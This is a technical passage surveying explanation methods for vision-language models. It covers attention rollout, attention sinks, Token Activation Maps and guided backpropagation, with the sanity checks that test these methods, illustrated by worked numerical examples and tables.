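| Regions attending to regions | 91.4% |
| Regions attending to words | 68.1% |
| Words attending to regions | 52.8% |
| Words attending to words | 37.9% |

In this model, [CLS] belongs to the language stream. The large drop in the last row suggests that much of the processing happens among the words after they have received visual information. A modality score would count all attention to those words as attention to text. Changing the question and observing the answer measures more directly how much a model relies on the text.

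### Heads that pass text to the image

Cao and colleagues also counted the heads in which image regions draw on text. In a given sample, a head qualifies if at least one region gives more than half of its attention to text tokens:

$$\exists\, v\in V:\ \sum_{t\in T}\alpha_{v\to t}>0.5$$

The most consistent UNITER head met this condition in 92% of samples, and the least consistent met it in none. Only 15% of the heads, or about 22 of the 144, met it in more than half of the samples. UNITER lets any token attend to any other, so this division of labour came from training alone, whereas it is built into a two-stream model.

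The condition is lenient because one region out of 36 or more is enough. A head can meet it regularly while nearly all its regions attend to other regions, so the 15% is closer to an upper limit on the share of heads that mostly carry text to the image.

### Concentrated and even attention

Modality importance describes how a head divides its attention between two kinds of token, while the k-number describes how concentrated the attention is. The k-number is the smallest number of tokens that together hold 90% of a row's attention, often given as a percentage of the row's tokens. Kervadec and colleagues adopted it from earlier work on transformers. Suppose a word can attend to 36 regions. If one region receives 0.92 of the attention, the k-number is 1, or about 3%. If all 36 receive equal weights, the k-number is 33, or about 92%.

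Jaunet and colleagues used the k-number to fit a model with 136 attention maps onto one screen. Each head appears as a small rectangle, coloured by whether its k-number is below 12%, 25%, 50% or 99%. Because a head has a k-number for each row, the user chooses whether to colour it by the minimum, median or maximum. Suppose that, in a ten-token question, four words each attend to a single region, with a k-number of 3%, and the other six tokens attend evenly, with 92%. The median is 92%, so the head looks as if it only averages, even if "knife" is one of the four words and attends to the correct box. The minimum is 3%, but it would also be 3% if the only concentrated row belonged to the question mark.

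Averaging over questions loses as much information as averaging over rows. In the oracle, some heads, which Kervadec and colleagues call "bimorph", concentrated their attention for some questions and spread it evenly for others. All four heads in one layer showed both patterns over the whole dataset, but when a question required choosing a colour, three concentrated their attention and the fourth spread it evenly. An average k-number for a bimorph head would describe a moderate spread that rarely occurs.

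The pattern also depended on what the question required. Attention was concentrated in some heads for most operations that involve choosing between options, while it was even for questions about the weather or the location of the scene. When Kervadec and colleagues described each question by the k-numbers of 80 heads, the questions formed groups according to the operation required for the oracle, but were much more mixed for an ordinary model that used a detector. This adaptation of attention to the task would be hard to see in individual heatmaps.

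Kervadec and colleagues warn that the k-number measures only the shape of attention. A head can have the same low value for two questions while attending to different objects. A head with a high value can still matter for accuracy. Heads in which regions attend to words mostly had nearly even attention in the oracle, yet making it completely even lowered accuracy by 23 points.

### Attention rollout

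All these summaries treat each layer separately. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combined the layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the chosen token in the last layer. In a six-layer language model trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, they found that the raw attention of [CLS] was almost uniform above the third layer, so a heatmap of those layers showed little.

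Their method, attention rollout, starts by averaging the heads in each layer *l* into one table of weights, *W*<sub>l</sub>. It then accounts for the skip connection by assuming that half of each token's new state comes from its old one. Finally, it multiplies the tables from the bottom layer to the top:

$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R_l=A_l\,R_{l-1}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, in which every token attends only to itself, and *R*<sub>1</sub> is *A*<sub>1</sub>. A two-layer example shows the effect. In the first layer, the word "banana" gives 0.8 of its attention to the region with the fruit and 0.2 to itself, while [CLS] and the region attend only to themselves. In the second layer, [CLS] gives 0.9 to "banana" and 0.1 to the region.

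| Source | Raw attention of [CLS], layer 2 | With skip connection | Rollout to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "banana" | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Region | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After the skip connection in layer 1, 60% of the word's state comes from the word itself and 40% from the region. The region therefore gets 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 through the word and 0.05 directly, or 0.23 in total. Raw attention is nine times higher for the text than for the region, but the two are almost equal under rollout, which accounts for the mixing problem in the UNITER scores.

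In the verb model, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. Its advantage was much smaller in a sentiment classifier, where the correlation with gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow through them. It did slightly better than rollout overall, but doubling the number of tokens makes it take 16 times as long, compared with four times for rollout. *AtMan* (2023), a study of explanations for generative models, describes attention flow as needing too much computation for large language models.

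Rollout is still a simplification. It uses the same half-and-half split for every token and layer, whatever the real proportions. It also ignores the value vectors, so a token with a large weight counts in full even if it contributes almost nothing. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for what the rollout calculation describes, not for the actual changes in the model's internal states. Rollout also gives the same result for every candidate answer, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out.

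In generative models, the map can also partly reflect the order of the tokens, because each token can draw only on earlier ones. Early tokens are available to the whole sequence, so Abnar and Zuidema expected rollout to favour them unless researchers corrected for this. *AtMan* found a different distortion when it added the target answer to the prompt and rolled out attention from the answer's tokens. Large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches.

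### Moving between the grid and the picture

*VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Du and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool that lets a user go from the overview to individual tokens. It first runs a model on a set of examples, 100 in the paper, and saves the model's attention weights and internal states. The user then sees a grid of layers and heads, with an extra column for each layer's average, and chooses what the colours represent. Clicking on a head and a token produces two heatmaps, one over the image and one over the text. An animation can step through the words.

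The simplest measure, the mean of a head's complete table, is uninformative because the weights in each row sum to 1. In a model with *n* tokens, that mean is always 1/*n*. A mean over part of the table can be informative, so the tool offers separate means for text attending to the image, the image attending to text, and attention within each.

Aflalo and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a model that answers multiple-choice questions about film scenes. In one scene, a girl runs towards a couple in a garden. Using the grid, one could see that head 8 in layer 11 had the highest average attention between image and text, without opening every heatmap. In that head, the token for the girl attended to the girl, and "plants" attended to the plants. This is only one example, and a head with a high average isn't necessarily important for the answer. Users can also add their own measures, such as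 how well a head's attention fits the outline of a person, which is similar to the later head summary from *FiVL*.

### The chosen token in current models

Current vision-language models have no [CLS] token, so drawing an overview map requires choosing which token to follow. These models compute each new token from the final state of the token before it. If the answer is "yellow", the row to plot is therefore that of the last prompt token. The row of "yellow" itself shows the model's attention as it computed the next token. In a longer answer, each generated word has its own preceding token and so its own map.

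The choice of token also determines what the map can miss. Suppose information about the fruit's colour passes from the image to the word "banana" in an early layer, and from "banana" to the last prompt token in a later one. A map from the last prompt token to the image would then show little attention on the fruit, although the answer depended on it. Rollout is meant to recover such indirect routes, which a heatmap of one token's direct attention to the image leaves out.

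### Attention sinks

Attention maps of these models often contain bright patches in areas irrelevant to the question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that the patches stay in the same positions for a given image, whichever word the map is for. In one photograph, "knife" and "cup" both attended strongly to the same irrelevant patches. Language models similarly give much of their attention to tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call these attention sinks, and Kang and colleagues call the image version visual attention sinks.

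The sinks have a recognisable signature. A token's internal state in LLaVA-1.5-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and in sink tokens the numbers at positions 1415 and 2533 can be enormous. The same two positions stand out in the start marker of the language model on which LLaVA is built. To find sinks, Kang and colleagues compare these numbers with the typical size of the numbers in the token's state *x*:

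$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in D_{\text{sink}}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_k^2}}$$

Here *n* is the length of the list and *D*<sub>sink</sub> contains the special positions, which differ between models. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. In a list of 4,096 numbers, one number must then account for at least 20²/4,096, or about 10%, of the sum of squares. The method doesn't use the question or the attention weights, so nobody has to judge whether a patch looks relevant to identify a sink.

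In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the extreme values appear in the second layer and persist to the last. Most sinks lie in the background, but so do most image tokens, so location alone is a poor way to recognise a sink. On one dataset, 90.5% of sink tokens were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. On another, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

To test whether the sinks mattered, Kang and colleagues blocked text tokens from attending to them. This hardly changed the model's performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. They also measured how much each token added to the text tokens' states, which depends on both the attention weight and the value vector. Sinks added much less than other image tokens despite their high weights, but a heatmap doesn't show this difference because it displays only the weights.

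Averaging heads can make the problem worse. Suppose nine heads each give 0.30 of their attention to an attention sink and 0.01 to the patch with a knife, while a tenth gives 0.60 to the knife and none to the sink. The average is 0.27 for the sink and about 0.07 for the knife. After rescaling, the sink is the brightest patch in the heatmap even though it contributes almost nothing, and the tenth head's strong attention to the knife is barely visible.

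A simple correction is to compute the ratio of a head's attention on non-sink image patches to its total image attention. A head that gives the image 0.50 in total, with 0.40 of it on sinks, has a ratio of 0.2. Kang and colleagues found that heads with high ratios tended to focus on the relevant objects, while those with low ratios had scattered patterns. Blocking the image in high-ratio heads also harmed performance more than blocking it in random heads.

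They then moved 60% of the attention on sinks, including sinks in the text, to the other image patches. When they did this only in heads with high ratios, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on every benchmark they tried, although the gain on a standard VQA dataset was just 0.1 points. When they did it in all heads, the model could not produce answers and scored zero, so attention on a sink is not simply waste. A plausible explanation is that the weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute puts its weight on a sink, which adds very little.

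### How much attention the image receives

Researchers can also track the same total across a model's layers and as it writes its answer. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-VL in *SPD-Faith Bench*, a study of models that compare two nearly identical images and write out their reasoning. In the shallow layers, the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions at the start of the input, received a disproportionate share of the attention. The image's share declined steadily as the reasoning went on. Lv and colleagues see this as a cause of errors in which a model overlooks a visible difference and guesses.

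The image's share of attention can also fall simply because the model has written more text, since each new token must divide its attention among more tokens. If 576 of 650 tokens come from the image, perfectly even attention gives the image 89%. After another 500 tokens of text, it gives the image 50%, although each image token still receives as much attention as any other token. A decline is evidence that the model is shifting attention away from the image only if it is steeper than the decline under even attention.

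If attention sinks receive most of the attention on the image, a high total exaggerates how much visual information the model takes in. Looking at patches individually can instead understate the image's role. In *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the tokens within an input are to one another, on a scale where 1 means that two tokens point in the same direction. Image tokens averaged 0.38 and text tokens 0.04. Lee and colleagues argue that this redundancy spreads attention over many similar patches. If ten patches of a banana receive 0.03 each and one word receives 0.30, the patches together receive as much attention as the word, but the word ranks far above each of them.

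### Projecting image tokens onto a word

Some recent maps don't use attention weights. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the calculation that selects a model's next word. The model multiplies a token's final state by a list of weights for each word in its vocabulary, and a high result makes that word more likely. Normally the model does this only at the position where it is about to write. The Token Activation Map applies the same multiplication to every image token, using the weights of the word that the model generated, and keeps the positive results. A bright patch in the map for "fork" is one whose final state gives a high result for that word.

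Unlike rollout, this method produces a different map for each word. It also works with fast implementations of attention that never return the weights. But the raw maps of related words overlap. When a model had already written "plate", its map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. Li and colleagues correct for this by averaging the maps of all earlier words in the prompt and answer, giving more weight to words more closely related to the current one. They scale the resulting interference map to fit the current map as closely as possible, then subtract it from the current map.

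| Patch | Map for "fork" | Interference map | After subtraction | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 4 | 1 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| Plate | 3 | 4 | −0.76 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this invented case, the best scale is (4 × 1 + 3 × 4)/(1² + 4²), or about 0.94. The plate disappears, leaving the fork. A filter then removes isolated bright spots by sorting the nine values in each 3-by-3 window and averaging them, giving the most weight to those near the median.

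The subtraction treats whatever a word's map shares with earlier words as interference. That seems reasonable for "fork" and "plate", but less so for many visual questions. If the question is "What color is the banana?" and the answer is "yellow", "banana" and "yellow" should both activate the patches that show the fruit. Removing the map of "banana" could then remove the evidence for "yellow". Li and colleagues exempt an earlier word only if it is identical to the current one. They also observe that numbers produce fainter maps than objects, and suggest that the model may store some attributes in the tokens of related objects.

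Very large internal states are another source of error. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) shows that such states distort the logit lens, a related method that turns the results of the multiplication into probabilities. A patch whose state is ten times as long as another's can score higher even if the state's direction matches that of the word's weights much less closely. The paper instead uses the cosine of the angle between the patch's state and the word's weights, which ignores length. The resulting heatmaps for Qwen2.5-VL follow objects more closely than the model's attention maps, which the paper describes as diffuse and dependent on the choice of layer and head.

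Neither method shows whether the model used the displayed information to produce its answer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki note that the model predicts the next word at a text position, without using the final states of the image tokens. Any visual information in the answer must have passed to the text tokens in earlier layers. A bright patch on the fork therefore indicates that the model represents a fork there, but does not show that the answer drew on that patch. Li and colleagues compared their maps with object outlines, and describe this as a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

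Lv and colleagues examined attention maps and Token Activation Maps side by side to diagnose errors in comparing images. In some cases, almost no attention fell on the region that had changed. In others, the attention was on the correct region, but the model described the wrong kind of change. Without the model's answer, a heatmap from the second group would look like a successful explanation.

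## Guided backpropagation and the words of the question

The maps described so far show what a model attends to or represents, but its answer may not depend on either. A gradient map shows how sensitive the answer's probability is to each pixel of the image and each word of the question. According to their own literature review, Goyal and colleagues were the first to study this problem for visual question answering, in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*.

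Their model was of the recurrent type from 2015, which has no attention weights to display. They explained it with guided backpropagation and by removing parts of the input to see how the answer changed. Both methods estimate the coefficients in their linear approximation of the model around one image and question. The words and pixels with the largest coefficients count as the most important.

### Blocking negative signals

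Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary kind only at rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which are common in image networks. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let *h* be the unit's input and *G* the signal that reaches the unit from the output side during the backward pass. The two rules for the signal that the unit passes on are:

$$\text{ordinary: } [h>0]\cdot G\qquad\qquad \text{guided: } [h>0]\cdot[G>0]\cdot G$$

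A bracket equals 1 if the condition in it is true and 0 if not. Ordinary backpropagation passes the signal back through a unit only if the unit was active. The guided rule also requires the signal to be positive.

The rule comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, a study of whether image networks need pooling layers. They wanted a picture of what excites a single unit deep inside a network. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, checks only the sign of the backward signal, and it failed to produce sharp images for the higher layers of their network, which had no pooling. They combined its check with the ordinary one:

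| Unit's input | Signal arriving | Ordinary | Deconvolutional | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals, which come from units that lower the activity of the unit under study. This leaves the image features that excite that unit and makes the pictures much sharper. The method is reasonable for showing what a unit responds to, but as Springenberg and colleagues point out, the result is no longer a true gradient.

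A toy model shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose two ReLUs receive the same pixel value *x*. One adds twice its output to the score for "yellow" and the other subtracts twice its output:

$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$$

The score is 0 for any pixel value *x*. When *x* > 0, both units are active and receive signals of 2 and −2. Ordinary backpropagation adds these and correctly gives 0. The guided rule blocks the −2 and gives 2, so the map marks a pixel that cannot affect the answer. If there were only the subtracting unit, the true gradient would be −2 but the guided rule would give 0, so a pixel that counts heavily against the answer would disappear from the map.

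Guided backpropagation differs from ordinary backpropagation only at ReLUs, and Goyal and colleagues note that the language side of the models they typically use has none. Their method therefore produces a guided map of the image and an ordinary gradient map of the question. Jaunet and colleagues list guided backpropagation as a way to highlight the relevant words of a question, but the name is misleading because the paper they cite for it used ordinary gradients for the words.

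### Dropping a word

Goyal and colleagues call their other method discrete derivatives. To score a word, they delete it from the question, run the model again with the same image, and measure the change in the probability of the original answer:

$$s_k=p(a\mid i,q)-p(a\mid i,q\ \text{without word}\ k)$$

For images, they divide the picture into a 16-by-16 grid and cover one cell at a time with a grey patch. This takes 256 runs of the model, whereas a gradient needs only one backward pass. But occlusion measures the effect of a real change in the input instead of extrapolating from a very small one, and it works for any model, even one whose internals are inaccessible.

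In one example, the model answered "broccoli" and the most important word was "vegetable". In another, the question was "Is this a whole orange?", the model answered "no", and "whole" had the highest score, though the paper does not name the method used for this example. Both maps are plausible. The second is also informative, since a model that ignored "whole" and only checked for an orange would probably have answered "yes".

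Deleting a word often makes the question ungrammatical, and the model may respond to the odd wording as well as to the missing information. Deletion can also understate the importance of words that give the model overlapping information. If either "how" or "many" is enough for the model to recognise "How many dogs are there?" as a counting question, both words get low scores when deleted separately, although removing them together could change the answer completely.

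### Question words, adjectives and nouns

Goyal and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech to look for a pattern across the dataset. They took the 15 most frequent labels in the validation questions and merged similar ones, so that "what", "who" and "how" all counted as wh-words. For each group, they computed the probability that a word in it was the most important word in its question. They expected a sensible model to rely most on wh-words and nouns. Wh-words had the highest probability, followed by adjectives and nouns.

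This probability covers only questions that contain the given kind of word. "Is the boy jumping?" has no wh-word, so it doesn't lower the probability for wh-words. The result means that a wh-word is often the most important word in questions that have one, but wh-words may not be the most important words in most questions.

It is also unclear which method produced the result, because neither the longer version of the paper nor Goyal and colleagues' workshop version names it. Two clues suggest it was word dropping, which would mean that the paper's best-known finding about question words is not a gradient result. In the longer version, a footnote links to the question maps at an address that contains the word "masked", and in both versions the next paragraph discusses how often "occlusions" changed the model's answer.

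Goyal and colleagues conclude that the language part of the model has learned to focus on appropriate words. That is a reasonable reading, but a model that has learned only the most frequent answer to each type of question would produce the same pattern. Such a model answers "2" to every counting question without using the image. "How" and "many" are the only words that affect its answer, so they would stand out at least as clearly as in a model that counts the objects.

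High scores for nouns and adjectives also do not show that a model used the image. They would rule out a model that relies only on the first two words of a question. But a model can answer "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" by combining "color" with "banana", without using the image. Its word map would highlight both words, as would the map of a model that did use the image.

A word map holds the image fixed, so it can show which words the answer is sensitive to for that photograph, but not whether a different photograph would have changed the answer. Comparing the sizes of the word and pixel gradients would not help, because word gradients measure change per unit of a word vector and pixel gradients measure change per unit of brightness. A more direct test is to keep the question and change the image.

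### Why guided image maps look so clear

Guided backpropagation became popular for images because its maps are clean, while ordinary gradient maps are usually noisy. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that much of this clarity comes from the photograph.

They started with a network that had learned nothing. It has a layer of *N* filters with random weights, each of which scans the image one small patch at a time, then a layer of ReLUs and a final layer that computes a score for each class. Let *y* be a patch, *w*<sub>i</sub> a filter and *V*<sub>i</sub> the weight from that filter's unit to the class score. The patch's part of the map is proportional to

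$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(V_i)\,w_i\,[w_i\cdot y>0]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[r(V)]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[w\,[w\cdot y>0]\big]$$

where *r*(*V*) is *V* itself for the ordinary gradient and relu(*V*) for the guided version. The approximation improves as the number of filters grows.

The second factor on the right averages the filters that the patch activates. These filters all point to the patch's side of the space, and their other differences cancel out, so the average points in the direction of *y*, which means it looks like the patch.

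The first factor determines whether this copy of the patch remains. If the weights *V* have mean 0 and standard deviation *c*, the ordinary gradient multiplies the copy by 0, leaving only random noise. The guided rule sets the negative weights to 0, which raises the mean to *c*/√(2π), or about 0.4*c*. The copy then remains, and the patches together reproduce the photograph. The map is almost the same whichever class it is supposed to explain, because this mean is the same for all classes.

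The effect is already visible with two pixels and four filters. The input is (1, 0), a bright pixel beside a dark one, and all four filters are active:

| Filter | Weight for "yellow" | Weight for "green" |
|---|---|---|
| (0.92, 0.38) | 1 | −1 |
| (0.92, −0.38) | −1 | 1 |
| (0.38, 0.92) | −1 | 1 |
| (0.38, −0.92) | 1 | −1 |
| **Ordinary gradient** | **(0, −1.08)** | **(0, 1.08)** |
| **Guided map** | **(1.30, −0.54)** | **(1.30, 0.54)** |

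According to the ordinary gradient, only the dark pixel matters, and brightening it would favour "green" over "yellow". The guided maps for both answers are largest at the bright pixel, so they look more like the input than like an explanation of either answer.

This works with a realistic number of filters only if the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to keep the error below 0.1. When each unit received the entire image instead, 70,000 hidden units produced a worse copy than 64 small filters did.

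After training, filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches that activate none of them drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result partial image recovery. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, they compared the maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 images. The ordinary gradient maps differed much more between classes than the guided ones. They also altered a photograph of a panda almost imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a type of fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed considerably, but the guided map hardly did.

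Like VGG-16, the image network in Goyal and colleagues' VQA model condenses the whole photograph into a single list of numbers. The model does not use the question until that list is complete. Goyal and colleagues also report a weak match between guided image maps and the areas people choose to look at, but a partial copy of the photograph might also achieve this.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a map that explains what a model has learned should change when the model loses what it learned. They tested maps by replacing the weights of Inception v3, another image classifier, with random ones in 17 steps, from the output back to the input. They also tested smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

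Ordinary gradient maps changed when the weights did, but guided maps showed no change in any of the networks, even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues found that the guided maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. An edge detector can outline a bird, and a viewer may mistake that outline for the reason the model answered "bird".

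In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels. Guided maps did change this time, but most of a handwritten digit still got a positive score. The network had learned nothing useful about digits, but its map would have looked plausible to someone who didn't know this.

Part of the first result was due to a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the original code kept guided maps the same when the early layers were randomised. In their own experiments with VGG-16, randomising those layers did change the maps. The main criticism still held, because randomising the last layers made no difference. Sixt and colleagues also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Guided backpropagation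 and most other methods with modified rules scored very close to 1, and the remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

A classifier chooses one answer over another in its last layers. A map that ignores those layers may show which visual features the early layers detected, but it cannot explain why the model answered "yellow" and not "green".

### How far the criticism goes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have determined the results of the sanity checks. If a picture contains one centred object, a trained and an untrained network may both produce a map of that object. The similarity then comes from the image rather than a flaw in the method.

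They built tasks in which the right map was known and differed from a plain copy of the image. In one, each picture joined photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. After training, the guided map marked only the espresso, whereas an untrained network's map marked both halves. Guided backpropagation therefore responds to training under some conditions. But this experiment compares networks that differ in all their layers, including the early ones, so it doesn't test whether the map responds to the last layers or would change for a different answer.

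Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, ran the most relevant test for visual question answering. They used computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 simple objects and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", so they knew exactly which object held the answer. Their model answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly. For each method, they measured how much of the map's total value fell on the target object, and how much fell on any object:

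| Method | On the target object | On any object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The last method passes the answer's score backwards, dividing it among the units according to how much each contributed. Guided backpropagation did better than the ordinary gradient here, with about four fifths of the value it assigned to objects falling on the correct one. An edge detector would have outlined all the objects regardless of the question, so the guided map must have depended at least partly on the question.

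This result is compatible with the sanity checks, although Arras and colleagues present it as contradicting them and consider the checks too remote from the actual prediction task. The benchmark tests whether a map finds the object in question, while the randomisation tests check whether the map depends on the layers that choose the answer. In a question about the cyan sphere, the sphere is the right object to highlight whether the map explains "metal" or "rubber", so a method that ignored the choice between these answers could still score perfectly on the benchmark.

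The model's design probably also matters. The model Arras and colleagues used keeps separate information for each position in the image until after the question comes in, so the question can strengthen or weaken the backward signal at particular places. Goyal and colleagues' model has no such stage, so a good score on the first model is weak evidence for guided maps of the second. Arras and colleagues also used the benchmark itself to choose the best variant of every method, which nobody can do when explaining an ordinary photograph.

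A newer theory offers an explanation for both sides' findings. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, show that guided backpropagation belongs to a family of rules that pull the map towards the input. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the map *R* and the image *x*:

$$\alpha(R,x)=\frac{R\cdot x}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

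In the two-pixel example, α is 0 for the ordinary gradients and 0.92 for the guided maps. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of Nie and colleagues' theorem under weaker assumptions about the random weights. They suggest reading a guided map as the input information that the model used, rather than as a score for each pixel. This would explain why deleting the brightest pixels often changes a trained model's answer, even though randomising the weights hardly changes the map. This reading is limited, however, because an untrained network also yields a good copy of the image but makes no meaningful decision that could have used that information.

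### What carries over to the words

The criticisms that guided backpropagation copies the image and is insensitive to the last layers concern its modified rule. They apply to guided maps of the photograph but not to Goyal and colleagues' word scores, which are ordinary gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, makes the same distinction, linking failed sanity checks to modified backpropagation rules and missed features to gradient saturation. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomised weights in an image classifier.

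Sensitivity to the weights is a minimum requirement, and a map can meet it while ranking the words wrongly. One way this can happen is saturation, the flattening described earlier that makes gradients small when the evidence is strong. Suppose there are only two possible answers, *p* is the probability of the one the model gave, and *z* is the difference between their scores. The gradient for a word with vector *q* is then

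$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial q}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial q}$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16 at *p* = 0.8 but only 0.002 at *p* = 0.998. It is the same for every word in the question, so it does not affect how the words rank, but it makes scores from different questions hard to compare.

Saturation inside the network can change the order. Recurrent networks commonly use the function tanh, which levels off at 1. Suppose the score for an answer is tanh(3*a*) + 0.2*b*, where *a* and *b* stand for the evidence from two words and both equal 1:

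| Word | Contribution to the score | Gradient | Fall when the word is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vegetable" (*a*) | 0.995 | 0.03 | 0.995 |
| "plate" (*b*) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gradient assigns "plate" almost seven times as much importance as "vegetable", although removing "vegetable" lowers the score about five times as much as removing "plate". Dropping each word in turn gives the right order here. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the actual one, also addresses saturation.

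Another problem is that gradients are local, while words are discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a person can't type a word slightly shifted from "banana" toward "lemon". The gradient describes the effect of tiny shifts in a word's vector, and the nearest real word may be far away or in a direction that has no effect on the output.

Suppose the gradient for "banana" is (0.3, 0), with a length of 0.3, and replacing the word with "lemon" shifts its vector by (0, 1). The predicted change in probability is 0.3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The gradient for "color" is (0.1, 0.1), with a length of 0.14, but replacing the word with "shape" shifts its vector by (2, 1), so the predicted change is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. A map based on gradient length would rank "banana" above "color", although only the second substitution is predicted to change the probability. The prediction of 0.3 is itself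 unreliable, because it is a linear approximation and the shift is large.

Word gradients are true gradients, but they accurately reflect only how the model responds to very small changes. The experiments by Nie, Adebayo, Sixt and their colleagues used image classifiers, and Arras and colleagues examined only the image side of their VQA model. None of these studies tested how well word gradients identify the words that an answer depends on.

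### Models without ReLUs

The guided rule does not carry over directly to most transformers. Models in the style of BERT generally use a unit called GELU, and many current language models, including the one inside LLaVA-1.5, use SiLU. Both are smooth relatives of the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(h)=h\,\Phi(h),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(h)=\frac{h}{1+e^{-h}}$$

Here Φ(*h*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *h*. During the backward pass, a unit multiplies the signal by its slope. For a ReLU, the slope is 0 or 1, so the unit either stops the signal or passes it on unchanged. The others have no such switch:

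| Input *h* | ReLU slope | GELU slope | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

A GELU with an input of −2 passes on a small part of the signal with its sign reversed, so a signal of −1 becomes about +0.09. A guided rule for GELU could block this signal because it was negative on arrival, block it because the unit's input was negative, or let it through because it is positive afterwards. Each version of the rule gives a different map. ReLUs don't require this choice, because an active unit never changes the sign of a signal and an inactive one passes nothing on.

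The original reason for blocking negative signals is also weaker for GELUs. A ReLU's output is never negative, so a negative gradient at its output means the unit's activity lowers the score. A GELU with an input of −1 has an output of −0.16. If the gradient at that output is −1, the unit's contribution to the score, in the linear approximation, is −0.16 × −1 = +0.16, so blocking the signal would remove evidence in favour of the answer.

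Much of the signal in a transformer also bypasses GELU and SiLU units through attention and skip connections, so a guided rule for these units would filter only part of it. If a model uses GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU, a program that applies the original rule only at ReLUs will return the ordinary gradient, even if the picture is labeled "guided backpropagation".

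## Testing which question words matter in transformer models

Guided backpropagation has no clear counterpart in networks without ReLUs, which include most transformers, so researchers needed other ways to identify the important words in a question. The main candidates are integrated gradients, attention weights multiplied by their gradients, and Shapley values, a method from game theory. Researchers check the resulting scores by editing the question and seeing whether the answer changes. Such experiments began with the models of 2016.

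### Answers that settle early

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, gave models increasingly long parts of each question, starting from the first word. For the question "How many different directions are the benches facing?", the recurrent model without attention answered "yes" to "How" and "2" to "How many". It kept answering "2" as the rest of the question was added, although the correct answer was 3.

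They tested this model, a model with attention, and the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge. After half the question, the models already gave their final answer in 40%, 49% and 45% of cases respectively. Some of this agreement must be luck, since a model that guesses twice at a yes/no question gives the same answer half the time. An early answer can also be sensible. After "What type of surface", the recurrent model correctly answered "grass".

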